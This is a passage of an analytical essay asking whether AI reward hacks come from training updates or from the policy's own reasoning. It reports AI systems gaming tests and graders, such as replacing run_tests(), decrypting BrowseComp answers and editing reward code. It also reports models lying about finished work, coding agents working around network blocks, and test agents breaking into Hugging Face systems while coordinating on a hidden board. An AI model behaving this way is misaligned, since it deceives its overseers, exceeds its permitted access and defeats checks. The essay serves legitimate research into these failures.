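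Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch "belief" too far, because a model-free system cannot predict what its action will do. They therefore suggest another of Duff's tests, which is whether the agent would regard the act as a failure if the outcome didn't occur. Many of these systems store an estimate of future reward, so one could look for something like disappointment. The boat that stored a value of 2.7 for entering the lagoon would register a large error if it then earned nothing.

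They also have a practical reason for wanting a broad notion of intent. Competition law often forbids conduct intended to drive other companies out of business, and definitions of fraud usually require an intention to deceive. If algorithms never had intentions, such laws could not apply to their actions.

The best reply comes from Markus Schlosser, a philosopher Ashton and Franklin rely on. He allows habitual acts to be intentional, but only if the agent consciously formed a relevant intention at some point, even if not at the time of the act. A driver may change gear without thinking, but they once decided to learn to drive, and they will stop reaching for the gear lever after hearing that the car is an automatic. The boat never formed an intention to score points, and nothing it could observe during a race would make it stop circling when the points ran out. After training, the frozen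 boat also fails the disappointment test, because it may still store the figure of 2.7 but no longer compares it with what it earns.

Ashton and Franklin almost accept this conclusion themselves. They write that it may be possible to call model-free systems intentional only together with the environment that trained them, because the policy alone doesn't contain the information that shaped its strategy. A court might find that enough to apply a law about intent. But if the intention exists only when we include the training environment, the frozen boat doesn't have it during a race.

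## The view that training and the policy share the credit

A reward hack can have a general cause in training and a particular cause in the episode. Suppose a policy has earned reward on hundreds of programming tasks by finding a stored answer, and updates have strengthened its habit of looking for one before starting work. A new task has no stored answer, but the policy notices a log file that records which outputs passed and builds its submission from that. The policy was looking because of its training, but it worked out what to do with the log by reasoning during the episode.

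On the shared view, many hacks by recent language models arise because training updates select a general disposition to look for exploits, and the policy then devises a particular exploit. The CoastRunners boat does not fit this account, because updates reinforced the circling itself and left the policy nothing to devise.

### Learned optimisers

The standard vocabulary for this division of labour comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. Most policies it produces are more like the bottle cap, but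 it can also produce a policy that runs its own search, which the paper calls a *mesa-optimiser*. Programmers choose the objective for training, but nobody chooses the objective of the policy's own search, which only needs to have led to good scores in training.

People who hold this view measure in bits how much training's search and the policy's search each contribute, where one bit halves the set of possibilities. An exploit that appears by chance once in a million episodes takes about 20 bits to find. If training on other tasks raises its frequency to one in a thousand before the policy encounters the task, training has supplied about 10 of those bits, and the policy's search must supply the rest.

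A rough model in the same paper suggests when training will leave work to the policy. Let P be the number of bits training can supply in total, N the number of different kinds of task, x the number of bits that the policy's own search adds on each task, and f(x) what training must spend to build a search that good. Each task then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide its direct tuning among all the tasks, whereas the policy can use its whole search on whichever task it faces. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that P is 1,000 bits and that building a search worth 30 bits on each task uses 600 of them, leaving 400 for direct tuning. With 10 kinds of task, tuning alone gives each task 100 bits, while building the search gives each 40 + 30 = 70. With 100 kinds, tuning alone gives each task 10 bits, while building the search gives each 4 + 30 = 34.

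The boat had one course to learn, while language models train on many different tasks, which in the theoretical model favours policies that search. But the theoretical model assumes that every task needs a completely different strategy, and the same reward hack often works on many tasks. Replacing run_tests() can work on thousands of exercises, so a policy could learn that trick by rote while also learning to search for other strategies.

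The definition of an optimiser is also stricter than the shared view needs. A policy that uses a trick because it expects the trick to work is choosing a means to an end, even if it never compared the trick with alternatives.

### Trial and error in context

A policy can also find an exploit by trial and error without any updates, as the models that cheated at Wordle did. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave several OpenAI models a task they could pass only by editing a checklist so that the user would believe they had finished important research tasks that they had not done. The researchers never changed the models' weights. After each failed attempt, they showed the model its score and told it to reflect on how to improve. The next attempt began with the earlier attempts and reflections still in the model's context, which is the text it can read.

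GPT-4o-mini found the exploit in 2% of these series, although it had never found it in 10,000 separate attempts without feedback. Having several tries does not explain the difference, because no successes in 10,000 attempts suggests a true rate below about 0.03%, and at that rate even twenty independent tries would succeed less than 0.6% of the time. More capable models found the exploit more often, at rates of up to 97%, and after fewer reflections.

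The discovery can therefore be credited to the episode, but it is less clear how much the models foresaw. In a related task, a model that had already trained on two easier exploits first reported honestly that its checklist was incomplete. After reflecting on its low reward, it planned to lie and then did. But McKee-Reid and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration, and they note that in other cases the model was trying to help by completing the remaining items, although according to the prompt it was too late.

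Later models still adapt to bad feedback in this way. *COBALT* (2026) gave code-writing models the results of faulty test cases. The models could revise their programs but not the tests, and even the latest ones often exploited the faulty feedback. Training on deliberately faulty feedback reduced this behaviour but did not end it. Some of it may be misplaced trust, since a programmer who believed a wrong test would also change a correct program to pass it.

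The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* distinguishes reward hacking during training from reward hacking during inference, when the weights stay fixed. An exploit that a policy discovers in context during inference can carry over into training if developers then train the policy on it.

### The Baldwin effect

Biologists call a similar shift from learning to inheritance the Baldwin effect. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that what animals learn can steer evolution, even though their offspring do not inherit it. If some birds survive by slowly learning to open a new kind of nut, chicks born with a slight knack for it will learn faster and leave more offspring. After many generations, the birds may open the nuts with hardly any learning.

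The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated this *Baldwin effect* in 1987. Their organisms had 20 switches, and only one combination of settings, out of about a million, was useful. Genes fixed some of the switches, and each organism guessed settings for the others during its life. Organisms whose genes had fixed more switches correctly found the combination sooner and left more offspring. Without guessing, an organism with almost all the right settings would have had no advantage over one with none, so selection could not have favored it. Genes for the correct settings spread, but some guessing remained, because once guessing was quick, eliminating it brought little advantage.

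A reward hack could follow a similar path. The policy might at first have to work out the exploit, then later use it as soon as it recognises the opportunity, because episodes that reach the exploit with less reasoning score just as well. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to shift work from the policy to training, so developers who penalise long episodes may speed up this change.

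Training reinforces successful behavior more directly than evolution does. In Baldwin's account, genes do not copy what an animal learned, so selection can act only when helpful inherited variation appears. A training update acts on the words and actions that made the episode succeed.

McKee-Reid and colleagues tested the first part of this path. They trained GPT-4o-mini on successful attempts that it had reached through reflection, then tested it without feedback. In two of three runs, the trained model occasionally edited the code that calculated its own reward, which it had not been trained to do. Models trained on successful single attempts never did so. This is weak evidence, because successful edits were very rare and two of the three comparison runs stopped early for lack of successful examples. The trained model no longer needed earlier failures to find the exploit, but it still wrote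 out a plan before changing the reward code, so the exploit had not become a habit.

### Whether hacking transfers between tasks

If training selects a general disposition, rewarding a policy for some exploits should make it more likely to use others. Researchers first tested this by training GPT-3.5 Turbo for 15 rounds on four sets of questions with flawed scoring, including ones that rewarded telling people what they wanted to hear. Cheating on four other sets became 2.6 times as common on average. In one of these, the model chose between sound code that failed a mistaken test and code that merely listed the expected answers. Cheating rose by 19 percentage points on that set, but by only one point on another.

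The model's written reasoning also mentioned more often how its answers would be evaluated. Putting twenty high-scoring example answers in the prompt also increased cheating on new kinds of question, so weight updates were not essential to the rise. All the questions were multiple choice, so the experiments tested whether the model would pick an exploit, not whether it could devise one.

Later experiments found that the effects could spread beyond cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites Taylor and colleagues (2025), who found that training on low-stakes reward hacks led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied a model that learned to cheat in the coding environments the company uses for its own training. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring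 and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Sabotaging safety research does not obviously follow from a disposition to look for exploits, so the updates seem to have strengthened something broader. What they strengthen may also depend on the prompt. The Anthropic researchers had more success with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model can still earn reward by cheating, but it is now following instructions when it does. Rewarding the same exploit can therefore strengthen different dispositions, so counting rewarded exploits is not enough to predict what will transfer. Rogero adds that researchers poorly understand why the method works and that it has gaps.

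Transfer also varies between models. *Investigating reward hacking*, from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers trained models to imitate examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13.

| Model after training | New exploits used when asked to look for them | New exploits used when not asked |
|---|---|---|
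| GPT-OSS 20B, from OpenAI | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B, from Alibaba | about 35% | under 5% |

The two models were about equally able to find the new exploits, so the difference was in how readily they used them without being asked. EleutherAI also found that training mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, with a few exceptions. This fits the shared view well, since the models already had most of the ability to find exploits and training changed how often they looked. But these models learned from examples someone had prepared. When EleutherAI instead used reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen 3 models, the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

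GPT-OSS may have used the new exploits because it expected them to pass, or it may have used them out of habit because the new problems resembled ones where it had learned to write suspicious code. The models could have worked out each exploit from the hints in EleutherAI's problem descriptions, but the success rates do not show whether they did.

### Other commands in Qwen3-Coder-Next

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a series of related exploits that Alibaba's Qwen team encountered while training a coding model with reinforcement learning. The tasks came from real software projects, and a project's later history could contain the finished fix. The team followed standard practice and removed the links and labels that led to this history. Later in training, the policy began to reach it in other ways, such as reconnecting its copy of the project to GitHub or downloading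 the project again. The team then blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a tool for network access, and sent the policy a message about the prohibited action. After inspecting episodes by hand, the team reported that the exploits had effectively disappeared.

Rogero describes these agents as trying to work around the block with other commands, which sounds like problem-solving within an episode. The Qwen report, however, describes a change over the course of training. It does not say whether any single agent tried one command, failed and switched to another. The late appearance of the new commands does not show how they arose.

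The variety of commands suggests something more general than a fixed response, since updates that reinforced one way of downloading a project would not obviously teach the policy another. But a language model can already produce many download commands, and updates could have reinforced each one separately after it happened to appear. To test which explanation is right, the team could take a version of the policy that had earned reward with only one command, block that command, and see whether the policy used another in the first episode after the block.

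In *SWE-Master* (2026), by contrast, the researchers blocked such shortcuts from the start of training. The policy still tried to retrieve finished fixes, so it seems to have attempted the exploit without first earning reward for it. When the researchers removed the block, the policy's scores fell slightly, which they think happened because it had too little practice with the shortcut to use it well. If they are right, the policy came up with the exploit itself but would have needed training to become good at it, which is nearly the reverse of the usual account of shared credit.

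### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is one copy of a model working on a task with software tools. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test, called ExploitGym, asked each agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data by using a specified weakness in a program. Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

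Two reports from August describe the agents' aim differently. OpenAI writes that they were trying to find solutions online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the automated scorer. METR's account seems more convincing for the attack itself, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They thought this was not enough, because they had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would read a record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

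As METR understands it, OpenAI never ran this check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Their mistake is the best evidence for an episode-level explanation. The weights were fixed, and no reward in the test depended on getting past the check. The agents worked for days to get past a check they wrongly believed the grader would run, and their written reasoning explained why they thought it mattered.

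The agents' own scores do not explain everything they did. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for others. A policy that acted only to raise its own score would have had little reason to help. But recruiters on the board often approached agents that were running out of budget, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose.

METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI did, and found precedents for much of it in the training of the research model or the runs that contributed to it:

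- One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the setup to reach the original, copied it and earned reward.
- Agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, especially when the tools they expected did not work, and sometimes earned reward for it.
- In rare cases, agents learned to leave messages for each other in shared systems. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training with an official collaboration tool.
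- Some agents tried to hide their cheating from automated graders.

Even the choice of Hugging Face may not have been new, since in May an agent in a training run had used exposed credentials to look for a file there. But the agents in July still had to work out a lot themselves. OpenAI had replaced the system that held the earlier messages, so the agents found a new way to communicate. They also passed on discoveries that no single agent had made in training. Much of this was trial and error in context, spread over hundreds of agents.

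Whether the agents acted on this disposition also seems to have depended heavily on context. OpenAI later tested how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. However, the instructions could have triggered trained caution without changing what the model expected to gain.

How much training contributed remains unknown. Cheating and probing became more common during training, but this does not show that the agents would have behaved differently in July without those rewards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR suggests removing particular parts of the training data and studying how the resulting behaviour changes, which could help measure training's contribution.

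### When "both" is an explanation

Training shapes the weights of every policy, and the policy produces every action, so both contribute to every exploit, including the boat's circling. Saying that they share the credit can therefore be a way to avoid choosing between them. To explain an exploit, someone who holds this view has to say what would have happened without each contribution.

Researchers could remove the contributions one at a time. They could take one policy that had earned reward for other exploits and another that had trained equally long on honest work, then test both on a new exploit, with and without the chance to reason or learn from feedback. The made-up rates below show how often the new exploit might appear under four explanations.

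| Explanation | Honest training, no chance to work it out | Exploit training, no chance to work it out | Honest training, chance to work it out | Exploit training, chance to work it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on exploits is enough | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Working it out is enough | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Each helps separately | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| The exploit needs both | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

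In the third row, each level has a definite share. Exploit training multiplies the rate by ten, and so does the chance to work things out, so each contributes about 3.3 bits. In the last row, removing either one removes the entire increase of about 9 bits, so the increase can't be divided into percentage shares, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. The claim that the exploit needs both is still testable, because a high rate in either of the middle columns would refute it.

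None of the experiments described here fills in all four columns. McKee-Reid and colleagues come close because they varied both feedback and training, but they tested their trained models only without feedback. EleutherAI varied training and whether the prompt asked for exploits, but asking for exploits affects how hard a model searches for them as well as what it can work out.

Training deserves a share of the credit only if rewarding earlier exploits raises the rate of new ones by more than honest training does. Otherwise, training may have contributed only general ability, as it does to everything a capable policy can do. The policy deserves a share only if it uses the new exploit as a means to an end. If it keeps using the exploit after learning that the exploit will fail, its behaviour is a habit that has spread to a new task, and a selection-level explanation covers it even though no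 update reinforced that particular exploit.

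## Could training alone have found the exploit?

Training alone could have found an exploit if chance variation and updates are enough to explain it. The easiest cases to judge come from systems that cannot plan, such as digital evolution, in which a computer repeatedly scores a population of candidate solutions with a formula and copies the best ones with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of such systems surprising the people who ran them, often by exploiting the formula.

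GenProg repairs faulty programs by altering their code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. In one reported project, the scoring code rewarded versions whose output was close to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many versions suddenly got perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One version had deleted the stored files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that version and all the others.

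GenProg's versions were altered copies of a faulty program and had no way to represent the test. They therefore could not have planned to delete the answer key, though someone who saw only the finished program might suspect that. Selection didn't even favour the version that deleted the key, because the deletion helped every competitor equally.

The other case looks even more like deception. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and can copy faster if they perform certain tasks. For one experiment, he wanted to stop them from getting faster, so his system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always used the same inputs, and that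 the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. The organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards. He finally stopped the increase by comparing each organism's copying rate with those of its ancestors.

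The organisms seemed to hide their ability to copy quickly from an examiner, and to change tactics when the examiner did. Selection explains both behaviors, because the test removed the organisms that copied quickly during the test and left the ones that didn't. So a population getting around a countermeasure over many generations is not evidence of planning. The same is true of a policy that gets around one over many updates, as the Qwen team's coding policy did when it found new ways to reach a project's history.

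### How a reward for playfulness spread goblins

Language models may be able to plan, so the case that training alone found an exploit has to rest on records. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of one behaviour. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, but it still counts as a reward hack.

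ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so it used the word nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs with these words.

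The habit also spread to responses where this reward did not apply. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks the habit transferred and then grew stronger through a feedback loop, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples. GPT-5.5 was never released with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

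A policy could in principle have worked out that the grader gave higher scores to outputs with goblins, and included them for that reason. That would not explain why it also mentioned goblins where the reward did not apply, whereas a reinforced habit would. It is less clear from the records whether the reward favoured the word itself or a more general playfulness, which the word may have spread along with. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would show how much the reward contributed, but not which of the two it favoured.

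### Training with and without a loophole

Researchers ran an experiment of this kind on the run_tests() loophole, which lets a policy replace the function that checks its solution. They trained Qwen 3 4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on programming problems with and without the loophole. After 200 updates, they compared the results on a separate set of problems.

| Model | Solutions that cheated |
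|---|---|
| Before any of this training | about 0% |
| Trained without the loophole | about 0% |
| Trained with the loophole | about 79% |

In another 14% of cases, the model trained with the loophole solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway. Practice at programming was therefore not enough to produce the exploit, which the policy learned only when training could reward it.

The first examples could easily have arisen by chance. Before training, the model replaced the function, or tried to, in 0.09% of episodes. Each update used 256 episodes, so even without reinforcement, this would happen about once every four updates, or about 18 times in 80. Cheating rose sharply after roughly 80 to 100 updates. The experiment doesn't show whether the model produced those early examples by luck or worked them out, although it ran with its reasoning mode off, which left less room for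 planning.

In a further test, the researchers removed every episode that cheated successfully, so that no update used them. Cheating still rose to 0.9%, and attempts to replace the function became more common. Updates could still reinforce other behaviour that often goes with successful cheating. When the researchers penalised cheating episodes instead, cheating stayed near zero. A developer who searches the logs only for rewarded exploits may therefore underestimate what training contributed.

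### Why the starting rate does not predict when cheating takes over

Deng and colleagues used the same loophole to study when cheating becomes dominant. They define the *onset* of reward hacking as the first update at which at least half of the episodes cheat:

onset = the smallest t for which Hₜ ≥ 0.5

Hₜ is the share of episodes that cheat at update t. If a run never reaches half, its last update counts as the onset.

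A policy that cheats more often at the start may still reach the onset of reward hacking later. The learning rate also affects the timing, and even runs with identical settings differed because they sampled different episodes.

Part of the reason may be that cheating on one problem affects others. Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, that tracks how likely the policy is to solve each problem, cheat on it or do something else. In simplified form, each update is

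new probability ∝ α × old probability + β

Both α and β depend on the whole batch of episodes. The multiplier α strengthens or weakens what the policy already does on a problem. If the policy was rewarded for cheating on other problems, the added term β can introduce cheating on a problem where it had hardly ever cheated. Under the simple rule for log-odds, a behaviour with zero probability on a problem would stay at zero.

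An average starting rate doesn't show which cheats are likely to spread. In a second set of experiments, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing only those. Before extended training, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common. Programs that simply listed the expected answers were much rarer, but they eventually became dominant.

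The SimHack simulator learned from ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the typical onset for a model with 4 billion under eight different training set-ups. Its average error was 11.3%. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict another five gave an average error of 23.5%. One set-up had no error under either method, probably because its runs never reached the onset. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

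SimHack does not model what a policy believes about its grader. Its success suggests that once a policy cheats in some episodes, the frequencies of rewarded behaviour are enough to predict roughly when cheating will take over. But it needs the starting frequencies as input, and Deng and colleagues estimated these from up to 1,024 attempts per problem. SimHack does not explain how the policy came to cheat in those attempts.

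### Exploits on tasks the policy probably never trained on

The main reason to think that training alone cannot explain some exploits is that they appear on tasks that seem too unusual to have been in training. According to this argument from novelty, if the policy was never trained on the task, no update can have reinforced the exploit, so the policy must have devised it during the episode.

In a popular example from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research (2025), researchers told language models to win at chess, and some models tampered with the game's files instead of playing better. It seems unlikely that developers had rewarded many models for this. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes the study as a single toy setting, and editing a saved game is an old way to cheat at computer games, so a model could have read about it many times.

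METR's cases from June 2025 are closer to ordinary work because they involve realistic software tasks. They mainly involve o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR also checked whether different instructions would stop the cheating, and Rogero reproduces METR's results for five prompts.

| Instruction added to the task | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
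| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The differences between prompts may be noise. All five rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with twenty attempts per prompt. If METR did run twenty, a gap as large as the one between 95% and 70% would occur about one time in eleven even if the two prompts had the same effect. The high rate under every prompt is more informative, because misunderstanding the task can't easily explain it. But it doesn't show where the exploit came from. The exploit could persist despite these instructions if it were a strongly reinforced habit, or if it were a plan by a policy that prioritizes its score over the instructions.

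#### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

A case from March 2026 is a better argument that the policy devises reward hacks. BrowseComp tests whether AI models can find obscure information on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that on two of the 1,266 questions, the model worked out that it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers.

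In one case, after processing about 30 million tokens and making hundreds of unsuccessful searches, the model began to suspect that such a specific question must come from a test. It first guessed GAIA, which it ruled out after checking 122 questions, and then went through other known tests until it reached BrowseComp. It found the encryption method and password in BrowseComp's public code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool could not read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face.

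Several of these details are hard to explain if Claude was repeating a practised routine. A policy that had been rewarded for retrieving BrowseComp's answers would probably not have started with GAIA. Claude also had to solve a file format problem that stopped other attempts. It tried the same strategy on 16 more questions and failed each time, because files were unreadable or pages required a login. In four cases, it spent so much effort finding the test that it never gave a usable answer. Training is unlikely to have reinforced a routine that worked in only 2 of 18 attempts.

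Anthropic pointed out that 18 runs had independently arrived at the same strategy. This makes a fluke unlikely, but all 18 used the same model. The model could have reasoned its way to the same idea each time, or training could have given it a tendency to search for answer keys.

The frequency of the behaviour is also easy to overstate. The Decoder gives rates of 0.87% (11 questions) when several copies of the model worked together and 0.24% (3 questions) when one worked alone. Anthropic's system card for the model also reports 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version, so the higher rate probably includes answers that the model found on leaked pages without identifying the test. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those 11 questions again, the model still answered 8 correctly, so it had often been able to find the answer honestly.

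By comparison, Rogero cites a review in which Cursor, a company that makes programming software, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to solve software problems. An auditor model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Training could have repeatedly rewarded looking up public fixes, so the high frequency of this shortcut fits selection well. The rarity of the BrowseComp strategy fits devising better, although it may also be rare because few questions require hundreds of searches.

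#### Exploits before and after reasoning training

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* looks for the same pattern across several models. The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In a data-entry setting, one task file is empty, and the prompt explains that the checking program accepts any answer in the right format. In a sales setting, the model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Two programming settings include a test that expects the wrong output.

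*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of models and found that exploits became 32% to 170% more frequent after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, where the "before" model had already learned from examples written by other reasoning models. The next smallest increase was 56%.

Exploits rose by 301% on average in programming settings, compared with 43% in the others. All the models had trained on programming and mathematics, which suggests that they carried over habits from similar tasks. But some of the increase came from greater ability, because before the training the models had more trouble with complicated tasks and sometimes did not get far enough to cheat.

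Without access to the models' training records, the researchers could not separate the effect of rewarded exploits from that of reasoning practice. The experiment with the run_tests() loophole did include a model trained on honest work, which hardly cheated. This is some evidence that reasoning practice alone is not enough to cause cheating, but the experiment covered only a small model, one exploit and 200 updates.

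### What else could explain an exploit on a new task

A habit can appear in a new place without any new thinking. For example, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins while writing software in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which is not evidence that it had devised a use for them there. The argument from novelty therefore has a gap, because a policy can use an exploit on a task that was not in training without having devised it.

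#### Transfer from similar tasks

Training may have already reinforced the exploit on tasks similar to the new one. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote programs that handled only the tests it had seen, and Anthropic attributed this at least partly to rewards for the same behaviour in training. Someone who saw this behaviour on a new programming problem, without access to Anthropic's records, could easily have thought that the model had just devised it.

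If transfer is the explanation, exploits on new tasks should resemble exploits that earned reward and be most common on tasks similar to the training tasks. Experiments have found that rewarding some exploits can increase the use of others, so transfer is a plausible explanation even if the training records contain no exact match.

#### Recall from pretraining text

Before reinforcement learning, language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including programming manuals, discussions of cheating and descriptions of tests. The policy may reproduce an exploit from that text. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* by controlling the text given to the models.

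Four open models received synthetic documents about how a common Python testing tool works, then trained on programming problems for 500 updates with a grader that had three known flaws. A program could end the test early while reporting success, return an object that tests as equal to any expected answer, or add a configuration file that makes failed tests appear as passed. The instructions did not mention cheating, but all four models learned to cheat. Two mostly ended the test early, while another mostly added the configuration file, so knowledge of the flaws did not determine which one a model would exploit.

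Hu and colleagues also made versions of the model that had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning. Other models copied almost no exploits when given these versions' programs as examples. This suggests that both steps mattered, but the evidence is indirect because it measures how often other models copied an exploit, not how often these versions cheated.

If a model finds exploits by recalling them, it should find those that people have written about more easily than equally simple ones that nobody has described. BrowseComp is a mixed case. Claude probably remembered that GAIA and other tests existed, and somebody else had written the decryption code, but Claude still had to connect these facts to the question it was trying to answer.

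#### A description in the context

The model may have learned of the exploit from the prompt or another document. In one of the eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, a multiple-choice question comes with a statement that the grader will give the most points to a particular wrong answer. A model that chooses that answer has decided to use an exploit it was told about. The data-entry prompt reveals nearly as much.

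Hu and colleagues measured how strongly examples can influence a model whose weights do not change. They gave models programs that a cheating model had written for other tasks, then asked the models to solve new tasks. The cheating programs mostly used the configuration file or the early exit.

| Model that saw the examples | Configuration file, 3 examples | Configuration file, 10 examples | Early exit, 10 examples |
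|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Each percentage is the share of new programs that contained a confirmed exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated with the configuration file more often as the number of examples increased, as one would expect if the context supplied the idea. Hu and colleagues suggest that the file spread more easily than the early exit because it looks like a normal part of a testing set-up. Some models may therefore have copied it without seeing it as a way to cheat.

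#### Devising an exploit and choosing one

If the policy recalled the exploit or read about it in its context, that is a good reason to doubt that it invented the exploit, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it used the exploit as a means to an end. For example, a policy may read that the grader accepts any answer in the right format, then make up a summary because it expects the summary to pass.

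Transfer from earlier training is a more direct challenge to the claim that the policy devised the exploit. If earlier rewards had trained the policy to invent a summary whenever information was missing, it might do so without any expectation about the grader. Whether an exploit was original is therefore the wrong thing to argue about, because a policy can deliberately choose an old trick, or combine old habits in a new way without foreseeing what that will achieve.

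### Records and tests that could rule out the alternatives

The explanations make different predictions, so developers could often test them with information they already have.

| Possible explanation | What it predicts | What would count strongly against it |
|---|---|---|
| Updates reinforced this exploit | Earlier episodes used it and scored well | Complete training logs contain no rewarded example |
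| A habit transferred from similar tasks | A policy trained only on honest work uses the exploit less | The honest policy uses it just as often |
| The policy recalled it from text | The exploit depends on something the policy has read | The exploit works only through a flaw invented after the text was collected |
| The context supplied it | The exploit disappears without the hint | The policy still finds it when the hint is gone |

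Training logs are the most useful record, but someone has to know what to look for. Much of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack had precedents in OpenAI's training logs, but someone who had read only the July transcripts of the attack could have mistaken it for something new. Searching the logs for the exact exploit would have missed many of these precedents because the agents' earlier targets and methods were different.

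Repeated attempts by an early version of the policy can show whether training had anything to reinforce. If n attempts contain no exploit, the true rate is probably below about 3/n. With 1,024 attempts at a single task, that limit is 0.29%. At that rate, a training run of 200 updates with 256 episodes each would produce about 150 examples of the exploit in its 51,200 episodes. To show that a lucky discovery was unlikely, researchers need many more attempts than training had episodes.

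Deng and colleagues came close to this by drawing 1,024 attempts for each of 992 problems, or about a million attempts. If none of them had contained the exploit, its average rate would probably have been below three in a million, and a run of 51,200 episodes would have had at most about a 15% chance of producing one example from the starting policy. However, finding the exploit in an early version would not prove that it arose by luck, because that version may already be able to work it out.

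Newly built tasks are the best way to rule out recall. The exploit should depend on an arbitrary rule that appears only in the task's files, such as a grader counting an entry twice if its serial number is a multiple of seven. A policy can't have read about that flaw or earned reward for using it. Rogero mentions a similar case in MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version, using various elaborate methods to get the grading criteria. The model was less likely to have trained on such new tasks, but it could still have learned elsewhere to look for grading criteria.

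Researchers could make several versions of such a task, each with a different flaw. A policy that repeats one familiar trick would succeed only in the versions where that trick works. A policy that finds a different exploit in every version may still be using a general routine that training reinforced, such as reading the scoring code and writing whatever it accepts. But following such a flexible routine is much of what people mean by working out an exploit. The more unfamiliar flaws the policy exploits, the harder it is to distinguish a habit transferred from training from a search carried out during the episode.

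## Does the policy's reasoning produce the exploit?

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or use a tool. Each piece of text the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a sentence such as "the grader only looks at the exit status" can affect what the model does later in the episode.

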